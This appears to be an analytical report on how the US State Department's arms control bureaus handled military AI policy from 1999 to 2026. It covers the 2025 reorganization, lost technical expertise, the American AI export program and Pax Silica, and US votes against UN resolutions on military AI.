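In Senate testimony in March 2026, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno described ET as leading the department's work against national security threats in cyberspace "alongside" CDP, which confirms that two bureaus with different superiors now share the subject. He did not mention any disputes between them, but he would have had little reason to do so while defending his new organization.

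### Where the military AI work went

The State Department does not seem to have announced which office took over the Declaration. The best clue is *H.R. 5247* (2025), a House bill that would write the new structure into law. As introduced, it would make the head of ET the Secretary's adviser on "lethal autonomous systems" and emerging uses of AI, and give ET the job of "mitigating threats resulting from military applications" of AI and other technologies. This wording could cover talks about how all armed forces, including American ones, should use AI.

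The other bureaus could also claim the subject. Under the same bill, ACN would handle verification and compliance with arms control "agreements or commitments", and the Declaration is a commitment, though nobody verifies it. A separate bill, which the House has passed, would have the economic under secretary develop international policies on new technologies. A Canadian official who wanted to revive the working group on accountability could reasonably write to ET, ACN or CDP, and the reply might be delayed while the bureaus decided which of them should answer.

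Both bills are proposals from Congress, and the department may have divided the work differently. But ET is the bureau most likely to handle military AI, since the House committee modeled its bill on Rubio's structure and DiNanno also assigned AI threats to ET.

### DiNanno's testimony and the older mandates

The law that created ACDA in 1961 set "ultimate world disarmament" as the goal. In 1999 President Clinton's plan for merging ACDA into the State Department made the new under secretary a senior independent adviser to the president on nuclear issues, according to Schwartz and Wier. The officials who launched the Declaration in 2023 asked for much less than disarmament, but still asked every armed force, including their own, to follow the same practices.

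DiNanno described the work on AI differently, telling the senators that ET exists to "counter adversary use of new technologies", including malicious uses of AI. He said it does this by "promoting American AI security as the international gold standard" and by "imposing costs on adversaries who engage in malicious behavior with AI systems". He did not specify the costs, which in diplomacy are usually sanctions, public accusations or visa bans. He did not mention the Declaration, American military AI or the possibility of an AI system escaping its makers' control.

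Promoting American security practices could still make AI safer. The Gladstone report warned that advanced models could be stolen, and theft would be harder if other countries protected their most capable models as well as the best American companies do. The same policy also helps American companies sell their products abroad, which the department now pursues through an AI export program. For either purpose, foreign governments would have to adapt to American practices.

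DiNanno also told the committee that the department had previously failed to "anticipate or respond to" the ways adversaries could weaponize new technology. The criticism was unfair to ISN, which had already paid for the Gladstone study and offered money to protect AI laboratories. Part of that study covered the danger of losing control of AI, which can happen without an adversary.

DiNanno's plans for ACN also included using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. President Trump had told the United Nations in September 2025 that he wanted such a system, and DiNanno promised to make it a reality "in the very near term". This could be a significant change, because the State Department rejected inspections under the convention in 2001, partly to protect American laboratories. DiNanno did not explain what data the system would examine or whether it would check the United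 States. If it only searched for signs of foreign weapons programs, it would be an intelligence tool, and American laboratories would be no more open than before.

DiNanno gave more detail about nuclear arms control. New START had expired the month before, and he said he would have opposed extending it even if its terms had allowed that. The treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it did not bind China, which expanded its arsenal while the United States and Russia were under limits. But DiNanno also claimed that the treaty had "enabled" China's rise as a nuclear rival, which is much harder to support because China could have built more warheads whether or not Washington and Moscow had a treaty.

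DiNanno said he was keeping his promise to reassess any agreement that constrains the United States. Taken literally, this covers every meaningful arms control agreement, because such agreements limit both sides. But reassessing an agreement does not necessarily mean leaving it. DiNanno also spoke of Trump's wish for a world with fewer nuclear weapons, promised an "arms control renaissance" and reported talks with the other nuclear powers. ACN's duties, as he listed them, include reducing "unintentional escalation". Confidence-building measures serve that purpose, so an official could propose one for AI within the bureau's mandate.

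### For and against the merger

Schwartz and Wier published their defense of the plan to merge ADS and ISN in June 2025, a month before Rubio carried it out. Schwartz had been a deputy assistant secretary for nonproliferation under Biden. They argued that the line between the bureaus was hard to explain to foreign officials, or even to other American appointees, since both had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear diplomacy. They thought that having one assistant secretary instead of two would not weaken the work, because the main obstacle to arms control was Russia and China's unwillingness to negotiate seriously. They expected funding and staff to matter much more than the organization chart.

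They also expected a larger T to have more influence. Adding the counterterrorism and narcotics bureaus would double its staff from 2024 levels and bring it large aid budgets. The under secretary could then offer a country a single package of military training, police aid and help with border inspections, and make some of it depend on cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a good argument for denial, but it applies less to mutual restraint, because aid will not persuade China to limit its military AI and gives the under secretary no influence over the Pentagon.

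Kimball reported that current and former American officials took the opposite view. They thought the department would have one assistant secretary for arms control and nonproliferation instead of two, and an under secretary with less time for either subject because he also had to deal with drug cartels and terrorist groups. They also worried about losing specialists to layoffs and retirement. Kimball saw the plan as part of a decline that began when the State Department absorbed ACDA in 1999, and he noted that the department had already reshuffled these bureaus four times since the late 1990s.

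DiNanno's testimony gives the critics some support. Only about a third of his 21-page statement dealt with arms control and nonproliferation, although he gave those subjects more space than any of his other responsibilities. Kimball's count of assistant secretaries is also correct, but it leaves out ET, whose head can speak for the department on AI, so the number of senior officials who handle AI may not have fallen.

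DiNanno defended the merger by saying that ADS and ISN were "often at odds with each other". The head of ACN can now settle such disputes, which saves time but can keep them from reaching the under secretary. When the bureaus were separate, the under secretary could hear both sides. Norman Wulf, the ACDA veteran, had made a similar complaint about the 1999 merger.

On balance, Schwartz and Wier have the better case about the two old bureaus, since nobody has shown that the division between ADS and ISN produced more arms control. But their case depended on the under secretary having a larger immediate staff and the department keeping its experts, and the plan they were defending came with a 15 percent cut.

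### The bills to make the structure permanent

Rubio reorganized the bureaus without a new law, so a later secretary could undo most of his changes in the same way. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee tried to prevent this. Representative Keith Self of Texas introduced H.R. 5247 on September 10, 2025, as part of a package to reauthorize the whole department.

The bill would require the Secretary to maintain both ACN and ET. It would also rename DiNanno's post "Under Secretary for International Security Affairs", dropping "Arms Control", which has been in the title since 1999. Arms control would remain among the under secretary's duties, along with terrorism, organized crime and narcotics. The bill as introduced omits the provision on attending National Security Council meetings, which is all that remains of the ACDA director's direct access to the president.

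The committee debated the package for nearly 26 hours and considered at least 225 amendments, according to Roll Call's *House panel backs sweeping State Department overhaul package* (2025). Most of the amendments came from Democrats, who opposed writing Rubio's reorganization and the closure of the foreign aid agency USAID into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) nevertheless called the nine-bill package "bipartisan" when it passed the bills on September 18. The vote on H.R. 5247 was 28 to 19, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 5247 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

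Congress usually passes State Department provisions by attaching them to the annual defense authorization act. In December 2025 it added three of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's bills, covering the under secretaries for political affairs, management and public diplomacy. According to AFSA (2026), the diplomats' professional association, all three had support from both parties, while partisan disagreement held back most of the package. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, listed the same three under secretaries in *Chairman Mast Applauds NDAA Passage with HFAC-led Amendments* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025). PolicySoup still listed H.R. 5247 at the committee stage in July 2026.

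The bill has little more chance of passing as part of the next defense act. In June 2026 the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Republican Jim Risch and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, proposed their own State Department provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Relations Reauthorization* (2026) highlights measures on passport staff, the inspector general for foreign aid and the use of AI in writing reports to Congress, none of which concerns the arms control bureaus. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense bill in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

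Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on January 3, 2027. H.R. 5247 will lapse then unless Congress passes it first. A Democratic committee is unlikely to revive the bill unchanged, though it might accept the merger of ADS and ISN, which the former Biden official had defended. Risch said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chairman Risch Opening Statement at Rubio Budget Hearing* that the reorganization was "executed quite well".

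### Structure or presidential policy

The president's policy explains most of the change in tone, because it changed before the bureaus merged. Work on the Declaration stopped when Trump took office in January 2025, while ADS and ISN were still separate. On February 4 he ordered a review of all treaties and international organizations to find those "contrary to the interests of the United States", as Kimball notes. Rubio announced his reorganization eleven weeks later and completed it in July.

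Earlier periods support the same conclusion. The United States left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty during Trump's first term, even though the department had separate arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. The department lost many of its experts on strategic arms because of the 2005 merger, yet a new president negotiated New START within five years. Secretary of State Rubio was also in an unusually strong position in spring 2025, when he became acting national security adviser. If he had wanted to argue for limits on military AI, he could have gotten a hearing at the White House more easily than most of his predecessors.

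The new structure could matter more under a president who wants such limits. ET's staff will have spent years looking for hostile uses of AI by other countries and will know more about sanctions and export rules than about testing American weapons. Foreign governments will be used to ET presenting AI as a threat from China. A new secretary could change ET's instructions in a day, but would need longer to find people with experience negotiating rules that also apply to American forces.

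On the first of the three tests, the offices in this period sought nuclear talks that might eventually bind the United States, but there is no public sign that they sought any limit on American AI. No dispute with the Pentagon over AI has become public either, and without a proposed limit, the Pentagon had nothing to oppose. The change of president in 2025 had already ended the modest position that the offices' predecessors took in the Declaration.

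## 1999–2026: technical staff and AI knowledge in the arms control offices

To propose a limit on military AI, State Department officials would have to explain what it covered and how to check compliance. If they couldn't, they would have to rely on another department, usually the Pentagon. ACDA employed enough weapons specialists to argue with the military about such questions. The offices that replaced it lost many of those specialists, and it is unclear how many people in them now understand AI.

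### What officials would need to know about AI

Suppose two governments agreed not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a third of its rated speed does about 3.3×10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 35 days, and 10,000 chips would need almost a year. Satellites could probably find the 100,000-chip site by its buildings and power supply, but the 10,000-chip site would look like many ordinary data centers. Satellite images wouldn't show whether the chips at either site were training a model or answering customers' questions. An official who didn't know this might accept a limit that nobody could check, or reject one that inspectors could check with chip records.

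Officials would also have to interpret model evaluations, tests of what an AI system can do. If a company reports that its model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a protected network, the model may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time. The testers may also have given the model poor tools, or left on safeguards that someone who stole the model could remove.

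Incidents would be harder to judge, because a company usually holds the evidence. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might start probing a Chinese power company's computers from an American data center. A customer may have ordered it to, a test may have gone wrong, or an intelligence agency may be responsible. The official who has to explain this to Beijing would need to know what instructions the agent had and whether copies are still running. She would have to request the logs from the company that holds them and be able to tell if they were incomplete.

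Arms control definitions have to be hard to evade. A limit on training could miss a developer who bought a finished model and improved it with little further training, or who trained a new model on a larger one's answers. New START's negotiators could define an eliminated bomber by its severed wing or tail, but apart from chips and data centers, AI has few physical features that a definition could use.

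### Where nuclear negotiators found their experts

ACDA had scientists on its staff. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), "top nuclear weapons experts" filled ACDA's strategic arms office, and their high pay grades reflected the technical knowledge the work required. ACDA also brought in academics as visiting fellows through a program named after William Foster.

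Most of the technical knowledge was outside the arms control offices. The national laboratories that designed American warheads sent scientists to advise delegations, and the intelligence agencies analyzed satellite images and signals. The Pentagon's Vela program, which began in 1959, funded much of the research on detecting nuclear explosions.

Some of these experts had a stake in the answer. In 1958 Eastern and Western scientists meeting in Geneva concluded that about 180 monitoring posts would probably catch underground tests of five kilotons or more. Physicists at RAND then calculated that a large cavity could muffle an explosion about 300-fold. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, had encouraged their work. A 1966 experiment measured a reduction of roughly 70-fold. The ban's opponents had found a real problem but overestimated it, and a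 diplomat could not have discovered either fact without scientific help.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who often work for the Pentagon, advised President Clinton before his zero-yield decision in 1995. Its panel included experienced warhead designers, so the laboratories could not easily dismiss the panel's conclusion that the arsenal did not need small test explosions.

State kept some of these arrangements after the 1999 merger. In 2004 its arms control bureau had eight people on loan from other agencies and two more under a law that lets universities and other institutions lend staff to the government. Nearly half of the bureau's $39.9 million budget paid the American share of a worldwide sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions.

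### Staff numbers since 1999

The available headcounts are hard to compare because they use different methods. The inspector general counted employees in 2004, while GAO counted staff positions, including vacancies, contractors, interns and people on loan. The 2025 figure comes from Yleem Poblete, who ran AVC in President Trump's first term, in the record of a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025).

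| Date | Offices | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | ACDA | Usually 200 to 300 | Staff |
| Mid-2004 | Arms control, nonproliferation and verification bureaus | Upwards of 352 | Employees |
| October 2004 | The same three bureaus | 440 | Positions |
| November 2008 | ISN and the verification bureau | 434 | Positions |
| March 2025 | ADS and ISN | Over 300 | Poblete's rough figure |

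The new bureaus also took over nonproliferation work that the department already did, so the higher staff totals after 1999 do not mean that State gained arms control specialists. The office for strategic arms talks shrank by half between the merger and 2004. In the 2005 reorganization, State also cut the staff working on multilateral arms control from 28 to 18.

The verification bureau, whose work was among the most technical, relied on contractors for about a fifth of its positions (23 of 126 in 2004 and 29 of 143 in 2008).

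The head of a State Department task force told GAO that Foreign Service officers had few opportunities or incentives to gain the technical experience that leaders of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus needed. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of the officers in the nonproliferation bureau won promotion each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had only two promotions from 2006 to 2008. By 2008, 12 of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus' 43 Foreign Service positions were vacant.

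In 2014 inspectors asked AVC for a multiyear workforce plan, a unit to identify emerging issues, and more open competition for outside research. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* records that the bureau carried out the first two recommendations and found an acceptable alternative to the third. The report does not show whether the plan brought in more scientists.

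The under secretary's office (T) was too small to make up for a lack of specialists. In fiscal year 2024, according to Schwartz and Wier, the comparable under secretary with the largest staff had twice as many people as T. An office of about ten people that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, space, arms sales and AI has little room for a specialist in any of them.

### The July 2025 layoffs

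The State Department began laying off 1,353 people on July 11, 2025, after the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block. The layoffs covered 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to CBS News' *State Department enacts widespread layoffs, cutting 1,353 staff as part of reorganization*. The department expected to lose nearly 3,000 people in total, including those who had left voluntarily.

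In 2008 the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus had 308 civil service positions and 43 Foreign Service positions. This matters for technical knowledge because civil servants can stay with one subject for decades, while Foreign Service officers change posts every few years.

Press accounts of the layoffs give no total for ADS and ISN, but former employees have described some of the losses. Mark Goodman, a senior scientist who had retired that February after 30 years in nuclear policy, wrote in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that the department had closed its entire office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy and an office in the nonproliferation bureau that led work on the nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) published an account by a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who had managed more than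 $50 million in nonproliferation projects.

Goodman suspected that a distaste for arms control led to the closure of the disarmament office, but he said the department gave no reason for it. His description of which offices closed is more reliable because he had worked with them.

The layoffs also reached State's intelligence bureau. Senior Russia and Ukraine analysts lost their jobs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs*, which cites The New York Times.

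The department said that many of the offices it closed were outdated or duplicated others. That March, Poblete had made a more specific case for cuts, arguing that ADS and ISN could fit into five or six offices and that they already had enough scientific and technical staff but were "overwhelmed by policy experts". Her plan would have kept the technical staff and cut others. Instead, the department closed whole offices, and Goodman writes that it narrowed the rules so that Foreign Service officers in them could not compete for other jobs. A specialist could therefore lose her job because her office closed, even if she was better than specialists who stayed.

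### Who in the offices understands AI

James O'Brien, assistant secretary for Europe under President Biden, told the same hearing that ADS had hired "very experienced people" to work on issues such as AI, but he did not say how many. He also praised ISN's knowledge of supply chains and trade finance, which is more useful for export controls than for judging an AI model. Asked about the staff's value, he conceded that turnover was high and that someone needed to find out who still worked there. After the merger, ADS's AI specialists would have moved to ACN or ET if they kept their jobs.

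ET received CDP's international cybersecurity division, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The division's staff know how governments investigate hacking, which would help with many AI incidents, but testing what a model can do takes different skills. Its head, Liesyl Franz, received a termination notice in the same layoffs, though she could appeal it.

CDP lost AI specialists before they could start there. It was due to take in staff from State's science cooperation office and the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology, including AI specialists and quantum scientists with doctorates. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) reports that the layoffs largely eliminated both offices. The department fired all five of the envoy's civil servants and nine to eleven people in CDP.

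Training could replace some of this knowledge. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) proposes regular AI training for every officer and promotions that depend on AI skills. But these are mostly skills in using AI to draft texts, summarize reports and rehearse negotiations, and a diplomat who has them could still misread the result of 20 failed attacks.

The obvious source of help with model evaluations is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models and works with companies that volunteer access. The Pentagon has more experience with weapons, and ISN hired a contractor for its 2022 study of advanced AI. It is unclear how often ACN or ET now asks any of them for help.

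### Why missing knowledge affects restraint

Suppose ACN proposed that armies record every target an AI system suggests and let other countries audit a sample. The Pentagon might object, perhaps correctly, that the records would reveal how the system works. An engineer might see that the army could remove the sensor data and still show how long an officer spent on each decision. Without such an engineer, the ACN official would probably drop the proposal even if she believed in it. After this happened a few times, her colleagues would stop making such proposals, and outsiders would conclude that the bureau favored military advantage.

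Some of the record fits the view that State's arms control bureau deferred to the Pentagon. In 2004 the American representative to the commissions that handled compliance with three nuclear treaties was a senior official on loan from the Pentagon, although State led the interagency committees that supported the work. The Pentagon also supplied most of the Declaration's content. But none of this proves deference, because a bureau that simply agreed with the Pentagon would have acted the same way.

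Lack of knowledge is only one source of weakness. The 2004 inspectors heard that State often lost influence by bringing conflicting views to meetings with other departments. ACDA's experts could dispute the Joint Chiefs' claims about detecting nuclear tests, yet President Johnson never got a comprehensive ban. Expertise lets an office argue with the Pentagon, which the second test of restraint requires, but it does not ensure that the president will agree.

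When an arms control office defers to the Defense Department, its position depends on whoever runs the Pentagon. This does not always work against restraint. An office that followed Secretary of Defense Mattis in 2018, for example, would have defended the Open Skies Treaty.

With AI, State may also have to defer to private companies. The nuclear laboratories worked for the government, which could require answers from their scientists. An AI company can usually choose which test results to share, and it has a commercial interest in how officials interpret them.

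### Access to experts

Diplomats may not need to be experts themselves if they can call on people who are. The Arms Control Association describes a cadre of experts spread across State, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. State also cannot match private-sector pay for AI specialists, a former official told Nextgov/FCW. Someone who left an AI company three years ago would already need help to keep up.

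New START is the best evidence for this view. State's office for strategic arms talks had only four people in 2008, and the United States signed the treaty less than two years later. But the Pentagon, which supplied much of the expertise, wanted that treaty to succeed. In 1995, by contrast, Clinton needed JASON to check the claims of laboratories that opposed a complete test ban.

State can therefore probably rely on borrowed experts when their employer supports an agreement. When the employer opposes it, someone at State has to recognize a doubtful claim, know whom else to ask and have the money to pay for an answer. A handful of people could do this for AI. Some could come from fellowships that place scientists in government for a year or two, though a fellow may leave soon after learning how the clearance process works.

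## 2025–2026: the State Department's mandate to promote American AI exports

On July 23, 2025, in the same month that Secretary Rubio merged the arms control bureaus, President Trump made the State Department responsible for helping American companies sell AI abroad. The department was already helping to keep advanced technology from rivals, and its arms control offices had asked armed forces, through the Declaration, to use AI carefully. A country that buys American AI may have to deal with all three efforts.

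The administration reasoned in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its general AI policy, that if the United States does not meet the world's demand for AI, other countries will buy from its rivals and come to depend on them. The plan therefore calls for exporting hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", while denying adversaries the computing power that advanced AI requires.

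The plan directs State and the Commerce Department to argue for AI rules that promote innovation in international bodies such as the United Nations, many of which, the administration complained, had favored "burdensome regulations". State is also to lead a diplomatic strategy to persuade allies to adopt American export controls. If allies sell what American companies may not, the plan proposes tariffs and wider use of a rule that applies American controls to some foreign-made goods. It also urges agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, naming Commerce, Energy, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies but not State.

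### What a package contains

In the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the Commerce Department to set up an export program for "full-stack" packages. Each package must cover five layers of the AI technology stack, so that a foreign government could buy a working system from one group of companies. The department's International Trade Administration added rules on suppliers in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

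| Layer | Contents | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips, servers, data storage, cloud services, networks | American content should make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value |
| 2 | Systems that prepare and label data | No supplier that a "country of concern", such as China, owns or controls |
| 3 | AI models | Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model |
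| 4 | Security for the models and systems | Same as layer 2 |
| 5 | Applications, for example in health care, education or defense | Same as layer 2 |

The first and third layers have exceptions. A foreign company can supply the chips or the model for a package sold in its own country if Commerce finds that this serves the American national interest. An openly published model can also qualify if an American-owned company installs and supports it, unless its developer is from a country of concern.

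Companies apply as a group, called a consortium, and Commerce selects packages in four steps.

1. An "anchor member" with its main office in the United States submits the proposal. It must name a target country or region but does not need a buyer.
2. Commerce checks within 14 business days that the proposal is complete.
3. Commerce consults State, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office on whether the package serves the national interest. They consider the program's rules, the order's goals, national security and cybersecurity. A proposal has a stronger case if American officials could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern.
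4. The Secretary of Commerce decides, with a target of 60 days after the proposal is complete.

American officials can then introduce the companies to foreign governments, and licensing officers can review their export applications sooner. The order also directs federal agencies to offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as far as the law permits. Selection does not guarantee any of these benefits or an export license.

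### State's part

Commerce chooses the packages, but the Secretary of State chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates federal financing for them. President Biden set up the group in 2024 under a 2019 law on commercial diplomacy, and Trump kept it. The change of president ended work on the Declaration but not export promotion, which was easier to keep because both presidents wanted exports.

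The order also makes the Secretary responsible for a single government strategy on AI exports. He must help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules, and must analyze foreign regulations that make American products less competitive. State Department officials reviewing another country's AI safety law must therefore consider whether it hurts American sellers, but no similar order requires them to consider whether it would make AI safer or whether the United States should adopt something like it.

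The order names no bureau. CDP, which had just moved to the department's economic side, is a natural place for work on foreign digital rules. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, is the official most visibly in charge and has the same rank as DiNanno.

### Pax Silica

Helberg's main project is Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. It began in December 2025 with a declaration by the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. According to *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, Helberg then told American embassies and consulates to turn the declaration into concrete projects.

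In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. State's economic diplomats collected the signatures, three years after its arms control diplomats had collected endorsements for rules on military AI.

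On November 15, 2026, ten of the Pax Silica countries signed a further text in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. It calls protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and proposes five working groups:

- policies that favor innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- security and resilience

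None of them deals with military use. The text calls the technology "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

The funding is less certain than the diplomacy. In March 2026 State announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, beginning in Panama, and closed applications eight days later. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or State had spent. It also found no confirmed award for the Panama project, but cautioned that this does not prove there was none.

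### Results so far

The export program opened for applications in April 2026 and received 78 by its June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, about two months later than its own targets implied, and had by then renamed the program "American SI Exports". Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 different anchor companies, because several lead more than one consortium. A second route opened on November 30 for companies pursuing a particular sale, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

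These numbers measure companies' interest rather than sales, and selection gives a consortium access to government help but doesn't guarantee a contract. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that "industry would pursue anyway". The first list supports their concern because it includes Microsoft and IBM, which sold technology around the world long before the program, and Salesforce, which says its products already support government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). To judge the program, Commerce would need to identify sales that a Chinese competitor would otherwise have won.

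### Three jobs in one country

Singapore has dealt with State on all three of its jobs. It endorsed the Declaration in 2023, joined Pax Silica at the start and signed the San Francisco text on November 15, 2026. The next day, Commerce published its menu of packages for foreign buyers. New American rules also extended license requirements for advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries that day, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese technology news report citing TechCrunch.

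Suppose a Singaporean company wants one of the 33 packages for a new data center. American commercial diplomats would want to close the sale quickly. Licensing officers would need to know who will rent the computing power, because a Chinese company barred from buying the chips directly could be a customer. Priority review should speed up the decision without making it more lenient, so the two jobs can coexist. But State has a say in these licenses, and its Secretary leads the effort to finance the exports. A State official who held up a license because the buyer's answers seemed too vague would be delaying a sale that her own department is promoting.

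If the package includes software that suggests targets to Singapore's armed forces, Singapore should, under the Declaration, define the software's uses, test it and train the officers who rely on it. The American seller has no such duty, though export rules may restrict who else can receive the software. The drafters cut the Declaration's provision on exports, and State has stopped working on the Declaration, so nobody there is likely to ask whether Singapore tested the software.

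Singapore has not chosen one side. Soon after the San Francisco signing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Chinese leaders and spoke of practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the AI cooperation organization that China founded in July 2026. In August, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), State had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June declaration that they must choose between the American and Chinese groups. Pax Silica is not binding, so State cannot enforce a choice. A country that can buy from either side also has less reason to accept strict conditions from one.

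### Can exports carry safety conditions?

Supporters of the program can reply that a sale gives the United States a way to spread safe practices, and that a buyer who turned to a Chinese supplier might get no protections. State's arms control bureau already takes this approach to nuclear power. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that in just over six months ACN had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. He said that these agreements have commercial value and also hold partners to American standards for safety, security and nonproliferation.

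The two purposes are compatible in the nuclear case because American law sets conditions on exports. Under an agreement required by section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a partner must normally accept international inspections and promise not to use American material for weapons. It needs American consent to enrich uranium supplied under the agreement or pass it to another country. If it tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the material back. Congress reviews each agreement before it takes effect. The main nuclear exporters, including Russia and China, also belong to a group that sets minimum conditions for sales, so a buyer cannot easily avoid the rules by changing suppliers.

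The AI program has no such law or group. The Action Plan calls for deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", and applicants must describe how they will protect the software and models they sell. These rules could prevent theft, one of the dangers in the Gladstone report. The selection criteria do not cover whether a buyer will test a system for dangerous behavior or keep people in control of it. They do include "other risk-mitigation considerations", so officials could add such conditions without a new order.

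At least one set of earlier sales carried security conditions. In November 2025 Commerce approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on the condition that both meet security and reporting requirements. These requirements are a form of denial, meant to keep chips out of the wrong hands. They show that Washington can attach terms to AI exports, but they are not evidence of safety rules on how the buyers use AI. Even good rules of that kind would bind the buyers and not the United States.

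### Does promotion outweigh restraint?

The largest amounts that State has offered or announced for AI-related work mostly support supply chains and denial.

| Work | Amount | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund (2026) | $250 million, intended | Advantage |
| Cargo verification, starting in Panama (2026) | Up to $50 million | Denial and faster trade |
| Helping partners protect sensitive technology (2024–2025) | Up to $30 million | Denial |
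| Risks from AI models that predict molecules (2024, again in 2026) | $4 million | Denial |
| Security of AI research (2024) | $2 million | Denial |
| Study of advanced AI's dangers (2022) | Up to $250,000 | Advice |

Money is a weak test, because some of these funds may never be spent, and negotiating a limit costs far less than building a factory or a port system. The nonproliferation office's offers also cover only part of its work.

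The AI export effort and the Declaration differ in the seniority of the officials now responsible for them. A presidential order makes the Secretary of State responsible for AI exports, and an under secretary runs Pax Silica. The Declaration also had an under secretary's support in 2023, but that did not protect it. Since 2025 no senior State Department official has publicly taken responsibility for it.

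Helberg has publicly defended both selling American AI technology abroad and restricting foreign access to it. At the briefing where he presented Pax Silica, he defended the decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. In July 2026 he defended brief curbs on foreign access to two families of models from the American company Anthropic, saying the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*.

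Efforts at mutual restraint have been much less of an obstacle to export promotion. The administration stopped work on the Declaration before it started the export program, so the program did not cause the halt. But the order now gives State's economic officials a reason to oppose new limits. If ACN or ET proposed that countries require outside testing before their armed forces buy AI, the proposal would need clearance from other interested bureaus at State. Helberg's staff could object that the rule would slow American sales and cite the presidential order in support.

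## 2025–2026: the United States declines to sign military AI commitments

The United States backed a general "call to action" at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, it was one of about 60 governments that endorsed a "blueprint for action" (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). That December it also voted for the first UN resolution on military AI. None of these texts was binding. Within 14 months of that vote, the Trump administration had opposed the next UN resolution and declined to sign the document from the third summit.

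### Three votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly then votes again. In 2025 three of the drafts concerned military AI or autonomous weapons, and the United States voted against all three. The committee tallies below come from Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) and from Stop Killer Robots. The Assembly tallies come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

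| Subject | US vote in 2024 | First Committee, 2025 (yes–no–abstain) | General Assembly, December 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Yes | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | No such resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

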